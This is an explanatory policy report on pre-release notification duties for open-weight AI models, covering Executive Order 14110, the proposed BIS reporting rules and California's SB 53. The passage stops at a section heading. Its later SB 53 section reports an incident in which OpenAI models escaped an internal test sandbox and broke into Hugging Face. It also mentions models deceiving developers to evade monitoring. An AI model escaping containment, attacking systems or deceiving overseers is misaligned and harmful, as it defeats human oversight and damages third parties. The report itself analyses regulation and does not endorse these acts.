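# Pre-release notification duties as advance warning of open-weight AI releases

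## Why advance notice matters for models whose weights are published

A pre-release notification duty is a legal obligation on an AI developer to tell a government body about a model, or the training run that will produce it, before the model reaches the public. The United States introduced one by executive order in October 2023, the European Union has another in its AI Act, and lawmakers in several US states and in Congress have since passed or proposed related rules. The duties matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer publishes one, no government can recall it, so any warning has to come before release.

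### What publishing the weights changes

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. In training, software runs the model on large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers. The weights then contain what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

Many companies keep their models' weights private and run the models on their own servers, which customers reach through a chat page or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights online, usually on a hosting site such as Hugging Face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, places both approaches on a spectrum that runs from models no outsider can use to releases that also include the training data and code. Most AI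 that people call "open source" is not at the fully open end, because the developer publishes only the weights.

For a government, the difference that matters between hosted and open-weight models is how much control the developer keeps after release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a company that hosts its model can update its filters, cut off a customer, watch for suspicious patterns of use or shut the model down. It can do none of this with a downloaded copy. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), anyone who has a copy can train it further for another purpose, remove its safety mechanisms, shrink it to run on cheaper hardware and pass the result on without the developer's knowledge.

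A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it worldwide after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on June 12 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The department later reversed its decision on Fable 5, according to Lawfare. Had Anthropic published the weights, the licence requirement would not have affected the copies already on other people's machines.

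MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, disputes the common view that a ban on published weights is pointless. He argues that people have to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law reaches all of these companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports part of this argument, stating that removal from hosting sites is a significant barrier for casual misusers. But motivated people can still find copies stored or posted elsewhere, and MacCarthy says the real difficulty is facilities and users outside US jurisdiction. An order issued after publication can therefore slow a model's spread, but it is least effective against the people who most concern a government.

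### The policy that depends on early warning

Governments could avoid the problem by forbidding open-weight releases, but so far they have mostly declined to. These releases are useful because they let hospitals and small firms run models on their own machines and keep their data there, let researchers examine the models directly, and let developers adapt them to languages that large companies neglect.

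In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, recommended that the federal government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict the weights of those then available. NTIA (2024) wanted officials to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and act when a model crossed them, which left open the option of restricting more dangerous models later.

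That policy works only if the evidence arrives before the weights are published. NTIA recognized that, without better monitoring, evidence that would justify a restriction might emerge only after models with the dangerous capability were already out. Its partial answer was to track what it called the "policymaking runway", the time between when leading closed models acquire a capability and when open-weight models catch up. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that gap at less than a year. Officials can use the runway to estimate roughly when a capability will become downloadable, but not to learn which developer will publish the model or on what date, both of which a notice can supply.

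### Notice, disclosure, testing and licence

People debating these laws often confuse four instruments, including notice and public disclosure. A *notice* is information that a developer files with a government body, often in confidence. *Public disclosure* is information that the developer posts for everyone. The usual example is the model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Developers mostly publish model cards on the day of release, so by the time officials can read one, the weights may already be online.

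*Government testing before release* means that officials, or experts working for them, get access to the model and measure what it can do. They must know about a model before they can test it, but notice alone does not give them access. Zhang cites the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

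Under a *licence* requirement, the developer may not release the model until the government approves. Of the four instruments, only this one stops a release by default. NTIA's recommendations treated testing as part of gathering evidence but grouped pre-release licensing with restrictions on access, for which the agency wanted significant evidence of risk.

The Trump administration's testing programme is formally voluntary, but MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) goes further and calls it a de facto licensing system. The programme's legal status still matters, because a developer that ignores a voluntary programme breaks no law, and one outside the United States may have little reason to fear intervention.

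A notice alone gives officials the model's name, a release date and someone to call. They can then ask for access to the model, line up evaluators, try to persuade the developer to wait, or warn power grid operators and banks to fix their software before a model that is good at finding flaws can be freely downloaded. Such warnings require no power over the developer, so they may be the most practical use of a notice where the government cannot legally block a release. A notice cannot stop publication or establish whether the model is dangerous. Zhang observes that US and British government bodies have acknowledged restrictions on open-weight release as one of the strongest safeguards, yet no clear mechanism exists for escalating to such restrictions.

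### What the notice is about

A notice may concern a training run, a coming release or the decision to publish weights, and laws differ on which.

Notice of a training run comes earliest. Executive Order 14110, issued in the United States in 2023, covered even planned training. But a company that has only started to train a model may not yet know how capable it will be, let alone whether it will publish the weights, so officials learn only that a large model is coming.

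Notice of a coming release is closer to the event, but "release" covers most of the spectrum described above. A developer may offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights months later, or never. Meta, for example, opened version 1.1 of Muse Spark to outside programmers as a closed model on July 9, 2026, and by August it was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2, as MacCarthy reports. If a law had required notice of the July launch, that notice would have covered a model Meta could still switch off, and officials would have learned nothing from it about the plan for version 1.2.

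Only a notice of the decision to publish weights warns directly of an open-weight release. The other two notices can still help, but they serve as a warning only if officials use them to ask the developer what it intends and the developer answers.

### Lead time, response time and margin

A few terms make it possible to compare the laws. The *trigger* is the condition that makes a notice due, such as an amount of computing, a level of revenue or a capability that the model shows in tests. The *recipient* is the government body that gets the notice. *Lead time* is the number of days between the recipient's receipt of the notice and the publication of the weights. *Response time* is the number of days the government needs to evaluate the model, decide what to do and do it. The difference between the two is the margin:

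margin = lead time − response time

Suppose a law requires developers to give notice 10 days before they publish a model's weights. The agency needs 12 days to test the model, 8 to reach a decision, and 5 to issue and enforce an order, for a total response time of 25 days. The margin is 10 − 25 = −15 days, so the weights go online 15 days before the government is ready. If the law required 40 days' notice, the same agency could finish 15 days before the release.

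If an agency needs more time to respond than the notice period allows, the warning comes too late to act on. Lawmakers can address this by requiring earlier notice or by funding the agency to respond faster. NTIA leaned towards the second approach when it urged the government to write its risk thresholds and possible responses in advance, which would leave less to decide once notice arrives. The response time also depends on the action, because a warning to software companies takes less time than a legal order.

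Lead time is the time between the notice and the publication of the weights, even where the law ties the notice deadline to another event. A law that requires notice shortly after a training run begins may give months of lead time, but those months are of little use if the notice omits the plan to publish, because the evaluation may not start until officials learn of the plan some other way.

### Why lawmakers count computing operations

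The most common trigger is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People often mistake this total for a speed. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a processor common in AI training, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, 10,000 of them would need about a year to reach 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 American order. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of that.

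Lawmakers had several reasons to choose this number. For a given training method, more compute generally produces a more capable model, so a developer cannot easily stay below the threshold without making a weaker model. The figure is easy to calculate, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design or data. The threshold also spares small firms, since Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million at 2024 prices.

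For advance warning, timing matters more than any of these. A developer has to estimate the compute for a training run before it begins in order to book the processors. A trigger based on capability would more closely match what governments fear, but nobody can test a model before it is trained. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as an initial filter to identify models for regulators' attention, with later, closer tests used to choose safeguards. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls the method "simple and clean, albeit imprecise".

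Compute is a very imprecise measure of a model's risk. It predicts how well the model predicts text, which tracks what the model can do, which in turn tracks the harm it might cause, and each link is loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise describes capability as an imperfect proxy for risk and compute as a more distant one. Refinements after the main training run can improve a model as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute would. There is also disagreement about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run, while the preamble to the AI Act includes later training meant to improve the model before its release.

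Better training methods also make a compute threshold less reliable, because developers can build capable models with less compute. Heim and Koessler expected this to happen gradually, and by late 2026 it was well advanced. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone can miss capable models, and Anthropic now proposes 10^25 for large developers. A lower threshold would cover more models, but it would not reveal which of them their developers intend to publish, because a training run looks the same from the outside whether the weights will stay on a company's servers or be released online.

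Five questions therefore apply to every notification law, order or proposal. What triggers the notice? Who receives it, and can that body act on it? What must the developer say, and does that include a plan to publish the weights? How many days before publication does the notice arrive? Whom does the duty bind, especially when the developer is based abroad?

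## Executive Order 14110 and the proposed quarterly reports

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from AI companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defence industries, sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and in September proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025. The order and the proposed rule specified in detail what companies had to report about training and security, but neither required a developer to state whether it meant to publish a model's weights.

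### What section 4.2 required

The reporting duties applied to "dual-use foundation models", which have at least tens of billions of parameters, learn from broad data, work in many contexts and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform such tasks. BIS repeated the definition in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024). Its examples of these tasks include helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses, which is appropriate for open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards.

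The order also contained numbers, which a company can work out before it starts training. The commerce secretary was to set technical thresholds after consulting the secretaries of state, defence and energy and the director of national intelligence. Until then, according to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), the duties covered:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations;
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold;
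- any computing cluster with its machines in a single data centre, connections between them faster than 100 gigabits per second, and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

The cluster threshold is a speed, while the two model thresholds are total numbers of operations. A cluster that just met the threshold would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed. Based on Heim and Koessler's figure for the Nvidia A100, such a cluster would require roughly 320,000 of those processors. Owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they trained models themselves.

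Companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. They had to describe their current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, and what physical and digital security measures protected the weights.

Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report any results they already had on four dangers: making it easier for non-state groups to develop or use biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.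 They also had to describe what they had done to reduce these dangers.

All of these subjects concern making, guarding or testing a model, not releasing it. The order did not require companies to run any particular red-team test before releasing a model, or to wait for officials to read the results.

### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had just described the plan at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. She said companies would have to tell the department every time they trained a new large language model and share the safety results for review. Her remarks appear in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*, by the technology site Techstrong.ai, which took them from Wired. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to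 Inform Government* (2024) described the purpose as access to key information about some of the companies' most sensitive projects.

On January 29 the White House announced that the department had used its legal powers to compel reports, and that developers of the most powerful systems "now must share this information" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024). The announcement did not describe anything a company had submitted.

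That September, BIS stated in the Federal Register that it had collected information through the survey, and it excused companies that had already submitted complete information from reporting the same activity again. But BIS does not appear to have published any results, not even how many companies replied or which models they reported. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) calls the exercise a "pilot survey" and gives no findings from it.

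BIS surveys are confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which forbids officials to publish or disclose the answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm national defence. The lack of public answers is therefore not evidence that companies refused to respond, but it does mean that nobody outside the government can tell whether any developer used the survey to mention a coming open-weight release.

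A single survey also did not satisfy the order, which called for ongoing information. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) explains that BIS already had the power to survey industries. The September proposal would have added regular reporting to BIS's existing survey regulations.

### How the quarterly rule would have worked

BIS released the proposal on September 9, 2024 and took comments until October 11. It would have applied to every "covered US person", which meant US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres, so a non-commercial group that trained a large enough open-weight model would also have had to report. A company formed under another country's law would not have been covered,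 even if Americans could download its models.

Two activities triggered a report. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS left models trained on biological data to a separate survey. It also specified that each multiply-and-add step, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training, counts as two operations. A developer that counted each step as one would have calculated half the true total and might have wrongly concluded that it was exempt.

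The other activity was acquiring or building a large computing cluster. BIS kept the order's speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second but raised the networking threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so the rule could have covered clusters spread over several buildings.

BIS expected the rule to affect very few companies. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and that the new respondents together would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It also noted that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

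A company had to report its current activities and its plans for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, had to cover everything planned up to October 15. Because notices were due every three months and each covered the next six, BIS would first have heard of a long-planned training run between three and six months before it started. A company that made its plans just after a filing date could have waited almost three months to report them.

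The first notice was only an email identifying the activities. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the deadlines ran as follows.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of current and planned activities | Company | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Detailed questions | BIS | No deadline |
| Answers | Company | 30 calendar days |
| Revised answers, if BIS finds them incomplete | Company | 14 calendar days, repeated until complete |
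| Answers to clarifying questions | Company | 7 calendar days, with extensions on request |

With one round at each stage, a company could take 51 days to finish answering, not counting the time BIS spent writing questions and reading replies. That would be quick enough for a model still months from completion, but if the first notice came when training was nearly over, the developer could have published the weights before BIS had the full answers.

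After a company had reported an activity, it had to keep filing for the next seven quarters. If it had nothing new to report in a quarter, it had to confirm that it had no covered activity under way or planned. After seven such confirmations in a row, it could stop filing until it had something to report.

### No question about plans to publish

BIS closely followed the executive order in listing four topics that its questions had to address: training activities and their protection, ownership and security of the weights, red-team results, and other information about a model's safety or about risks to national security. The list did not include plans to publish the weights.

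The topic of weight ownership and security comes closest to covering release plans, but a developer could have answered it fully without revealing a coming release. It could have reported that it owned the weights and kept them securely on its own servers, then posted them online the following month. The order and the BIS proposal treated weights as secrets that an adversary might steal, but an open-weight developer protects its weights only until it decides to publish them.

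BIS could still have added a question about release plans to each questionnaire, because the four topics were a minimum, the last of them was very broad, and companies had to answer every question. Advance warning of an open-weight release would then have depended on an official choosing to ask, and on the developer having already decided what to do with the model.

Even a good questionnaire could have missed a later decision to publish a model's weights, because publishing weights was not a covered activity. Suppose a developer finished a training run in March, reported it on April 15 and answered all of BIS's questions by mid-May, before deciding to release the model. If it planned no other large run, it would have reported no covered activity on July 15. It could then have published the weights in August without ever telling BIS of the plan.

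The rule also did little to help BIS act on a warning. It gave BIS no power to delay or forbid a release. The confidentiality of survey answers gave companies a reason to be frank, but it would have made it harder to pass a developer's report on to the power companies and banks that might need to prepare for a dangerous model. BIS could have shared the details outside government only if the president made the necessary determination.

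### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

The quarterly rule did not bind foreign companies, but many of them train models on computers they rent from American firms. Section 4.2 therefore told the commerce secretary to propose a rule under which US cloud companies would report such customers. The department published the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on January 29, 2024, along with a plan to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities.

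A cloud company had to report any deal it knew of with a foreign person that led, or might lead, to the training of a large AI model that could help someone carry out cyberattacks or similar misuse. The department left the technical definition of such a model to later rules. Until the secretary chose another definition, the order's default was a model that needed more than 10^26 operations and was trained on a cluster of the size described in section 4.2.

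The department gave four examples to show how far the duty reached. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a qualifying model on a US company's computers. In another, an American firm invests in a foreign developer, pays partly in cloud credits, and has reason to believe the developer will use them to train such a model. In the third, a deal becomes reportable when the American company learns during training that the model will be more capable than planned. In the fourth, an American firm that trains a model for a foreign client is responsible for the report, even if the computers are in someone else's building.

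The cloud company had to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. Foreign resellers of American cloud services had 15 days to report to the US company, which had to forward the report to the department within 30 days of the transaction. If officials asked for more information, the company had 15 days to answer.

This would have been much faster than the quarterly rule. In the department's first example the signed agreement was itself the reportable transaction, so a report could have arrived before training began. It also had to contain more than BIS's opening email, including:

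- the customer's name, address, owners, means of payment and internet addresses;
- the estimated number of operations, and the expected start and end dates of the training run;
- the type of processor used;
- how the trained weights would be stored and protected, and any security breaches in the past four years that had exposed weights or source code.

Officials could have used the end date to estimate roughly when a foreign model might be ready. The report did not have to include whether the customer planned to publish the model, and a cloud company may not know, since it can measure how much computing a customer uses without learning its business plans. The department could have asked for more information about national security risks, but only from the cloud company or the reseller, not the foreign developer. A foreign developer with enough processors of its own would not have appeared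 in the reports.

The proposal would have let the commerce secretary prohibit or restrict accounts held by foreign persons who had a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity. The measure was designed to deal with hackers who rent servers, and training a capable model would not by itself have met its condition. Cloud companies would also have had 180 days to comply with a decision, which was too long to stop a developer who had finished a model and was about to release it.

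Failure to report could have led to civil or criminal penalties. The department estimated that its proposal as a whole, including the identity checks, would affect at least 25 American cloud providers, and at most 1,837 firms if every telecommunications reseller sold cloud services. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced a comment deadline of April 29, 2024. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, which was based on a copy collected on March 18, 2025.

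### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

A president needs legal authority to compel private companies by executive order. For the cloud proposal, Biden used emergency powers over foreign threats, as he explained to Congress in a message printed as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. For reports from American developers, he relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president act to ensure that industry can supply what national defence needs.

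That choice attracted scrutiny within weeks. On November 14, 2023, the U.S. Department of Commerce received a request for internal records that mentioned AI together with the Defense Production Act or with "4555", the number of the Act's information-gathering section in the U.S. Code. The request also covered records that mentioned AI together with the White House or the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group. It was later attached to a court complaint.

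One objection to using the Defense Production Act is that it exists to help the government obtain goods and services for defence, whereas much of what Biden wanted to know concerned the harm people might do by misusing a commercial product. If the Act covers that, it is hard to see which important technology it would not cover. Congress had also passed no new law authorising the reports, so a large and permanent reporting system depended on a broad reading of a statute written decades before such models existed.

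The proposed rule also differed from the surveys that BIS normally runs under the Act. BIS says most of those surveys ask about matters such as employment, supply chains, finances and production. On a page about a survey of another industry, it tells companies it understands that their forecasts are speculative and will use them only for aggregate statistics. Under the proposed rule, AI developers would have had to forecast their training runs every quarter and then answer questions about their own models.

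In the proposal, BIS first cited the Act, which allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as needed to administer the law. This power expressly covers studies of whether industry can support national defence. BIS then argued that AI had become part of that industry, since manufacturers already used it in aircraft, tanks, satellites and cybersecurity software. It concluded that the government needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, in case it had to encourage more development.

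BIS used the same reasoning to justify the questions about safety. It argued that the armed forces cannot rely on a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate, so officials had to know how developers tested and protected their models. BIS wanted red-team results on biological weapons and cyberattacks because adversaries and terrorists might use these models to develop weapons, and defence companies had to prepare for this.

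Most of this argument stays close to the Act's purpose, because a government that may buy a product has an obvious interest in whether it works. The part about adversaries is less connected to supply and more open to challenge, but it is the part that matters for open-weight models. By BIS's reasoning, it would also have justified a question about publication, because a government that needs to know whether an adversary could steal a dangerous model has at least as much reason to ask whether the developer is about to release it publicly.

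Industry criticism extended beyond the statute. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to using computing thresholds to decide who must report. That objection also has some bearing on the legal question, because the Act allows the president to collect information "necessary or appropriate" to carry it out. BIS would have found it harder to show that the reports met this standard if its threshold missed many of the most capable models.

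### The request for faster reports

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, supported the rule. On its behalf, Chaudhry (2024) pointed out in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* that a model's abilities improve unevenly and unpredictably, and that an important change can happen within days, between quarterly reports. He asked BIS to also make companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them, and again in the next quarterly filing.

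This would have added a second trigger, based on what a model turned out to be able to do. It would have helped most while a developer was testing a finished model before release. A developer that discovered an unexpected capability for cyberattacks a month before publication would have had to tell BIS about three weeks before publication. But the duty would have depended on the developer looking for such capabilities and recognizing that they were unforeseen.

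Chaudhry also recommended a confidential channel for employees to report national security risks directly to BIS. BIS might have learned this way of a planned release that a company had no duty to mention. He asked for the raw data from red-team tests, anonymous profiles of the testers, and a register of large collections of AI chips. Although he was a prominent supporter of stricter reporting, none of his five recommendations would have required companies to give notice of a decision to publish weights.

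### Rescission and what remained

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instructions to collect reports from developers and cluster owners and to write a rule on cloud companies' foreign customers.

The department does not appear to have issued a final version of either proposed rule, and a proposed rule binds nobody until it is final. It is less clear whether the department formally withdrew the proposals, but that makes little practical difference. The proposed identity checks on cloud customers were also based on an earlier order, Executive Order 13984, but the mandate for the reports on AI training came from the order that Trump revoked.

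After the rescission, BIS kept the survey power it had used in January 2024. That power came from the Defense Production Act, and BIS held it through Executive Order 13603, an older order on defence resources. The department could therefore have sent developers another mandatory survey, including a question about open-weight releases, without reviving Biden's order. But without an order telling officials to ask, developers had no standing federal duty to give notice of large training runs.

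## California's SB 53

Eight months after President Trump revoked the federal reporting order, California became the first US state to pass a law specifically about frontier AI safety. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It took effect in January 2026. The law relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers must post a report on each new frontier model, but they may wait until the model's release to do so, and they do not have to send the report to the state.

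SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any later training the developer does to modify the model. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer, and the definition does not mention where the developer is based. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

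### A report that can arrive with the weights

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" on its website "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of each new frontier model. The same duty applies when it deploys an older model that it has changed substantially.

SB 53 allows a developer to publish its report either "before" or "concurrently with" deployment, so it sets no minimum notice period. A developer can comply by posting its report and its weights at the same time. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the clause the same way and tells clients that the report is due "by the time they deploy".

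Officials who first hear of a model this way have a lead time of zero, so the margin is negative however quickly they respond.

The developer also does not file the report with anyone, so it is not a notice. Even if a developer chose to post it two weeks early, an official would still have to find it on the company's website.

### Whether publishing weights is deployment

Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights makes a model available for all four, though any one would be enough, because people who download it can run it, train it further, copy the files and build them into other programs. A developer therefore cannot avoid the report by arguing that it only posted files and never launched a product.

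The definition excludes giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it, so a company can send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing a report. A public download page would be hard to fit into this exception, since most people who download a model want to use it. A developer that sent the weights to a few hundred selected researchers would have a better argument, but any of them could post the files online.

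A larger gap concerns models released in two stages. Suppose a company offers a model through its own servers in March, with a transparency report, and publishes the model's weights in September. Publishing the weights is a deployment, but a report is due only when the model is new or substantially modified. The statute does not define "new", and it leaves large developers to explain how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The company could plausibly argue that it doesn't have to publish a second report because the model is six months old and unchanged. Officials would have had six months to read the March report, which is much more warning than a report published on the same day as the weights would give, but the company need not have mentioned in it any plan to publish the weights.

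### What the report must contain

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include:

- its website address and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any restrictions or conditions that generally apply to its use.

A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its safety framework. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The definition covers only incidents to which the model contributes materially by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack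 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

Neither group has to state whether the weights will be open. Readers may be able to infer this from the conditions of use, because an open-weight model usually comes with a licence that lets people download and modify it. The release date would be the most useful item for advance warning if the report came early, but officials who get the report on release day learn only that the model is already out.

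Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. It must describe how the company reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model, and how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft or tampering. Like Biden's order, SB 53 treats weights as something to guard until release. It does not require companies to describe what extra checks they would make before releasing weights publicly.

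A company could promise in its framework never to publish the weights of a model above a set capability level, and California could fine it for breaking the promise. But a company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently drop the promise, publish the weights the next day and explain the change weeks later.

Fines can reach $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be fined. Only the attorney general can sue to collect them. The statute sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, though they must also publish transparency reports.

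### The confidential summaries

The state does receive one regular private filing. Large frontier developers must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, such as having a model write code or run experiments. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and sends to the office in writing.

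The summaries of internal-use risks that developers send to Cal OES could reveal a coming release, because companies often use a model internally before offering it to anyone else. If a summary described an unfamiliar model, Cal OES would learn that the model existed, and perhaps that it was good at breaking into computers. Officials could then guess that a release might follow, but the developer does not have to say when it will release the model or whether it will publish the weights.

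The schedule also allows a company to start using a model and publish its weights between filings. If a company filed on March 31, started using a new model on April 5 and published the weights on June 20, its next summary, on June 30, would arrive 10 days after the release. The statute provides for written updates "as appropriate" but does not specify that a planned release requires one.

Cal OES must limit access to these internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and California's public records law does not apply to them. The statute expressly lets the office share incident reports and employees' reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the sharing clause does not mention the summaries. This omission does not clearly forbid sharing them, though the office lacks express permission to send one to federal experts who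 could test the model.

The office's powers over the summaries are also weak. It must review the incident reports it receives from developers, but the statute does not require it to review the summaries. SB 53 does not authorize the office to demand access to a model, test the model or delay its release. The office could still ask the company about its plans. The filing portal is on the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's web page, so the summaries at least go to a part of government concerned with cyberattacks. According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal takes two kinds of report, on incidents and on internal use. It has no form for announcing a release.

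### Incident reports and warnings from employees

Frontier developers must tell Cal OES about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours of discovery. Both duties apply only after an incident has happened.

Most of the incidents on the statute's list involve actual harm. Even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A company might see such deception before release, and its report would then warn the state about a dangerous model that was still private.

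Incident reporting works less well for a model that is already downloadable than for a hosted one. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines.

An employee could warn the government more directly. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from such a risk. An employee who believed that a planned open-weight release met that test could report the plan, and the state could pass the report to the federal government. Chaudhry asked BIS for a similar channel in 2024. Employee reports cannot replace a routine notice because they depend on one person's willingness to come forward, but they are the only private channel in SB 53 likely to carry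 news of a decision to publish weights.

### The law's first year

Cal OES does not appear to have published how many summaries or incident reports it has received. From January 2027 it must produce an annual report with anonymized information about incidents, but the statute requires no similar report on the internal-use summaries. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the news site Mission Local.

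In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misaligned behaviour in models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company did not appear to have put them in place before deployment. The accusation suggests that outsiders can use published frameworks to check a company's conduct. But it came after the release, and if OpenAI had published the weights, even a successful lawsuit could not have recovered them.

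The August hearing was about a more serious event, in which OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. They included an unreleased model more capable than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A Cal OES deputy director, Jonathan Snow, told the hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

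This is strong evidence that the incident rule covers little. An unreleased model had helped attack another company, and its developer had no duty to file an incident report. The public learned what happened from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators whose access OpenAI controlled.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that by late August OpenAI had also announced that another upcoming model, Astra, had crossed a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The announcement gave governments a warning before release, but it was voluntary. SB 53 would have let OpenAI keep the result from the public until the day it deployed the model.

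The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and in November the Los Angeles Times reported that California had sued OpenAI over it. The suit alleges inadequate safeguards, not a late transparency report or a missing summary. The state does not appear to have fined anyone for either reporting failure.

### Why California chose disclosure

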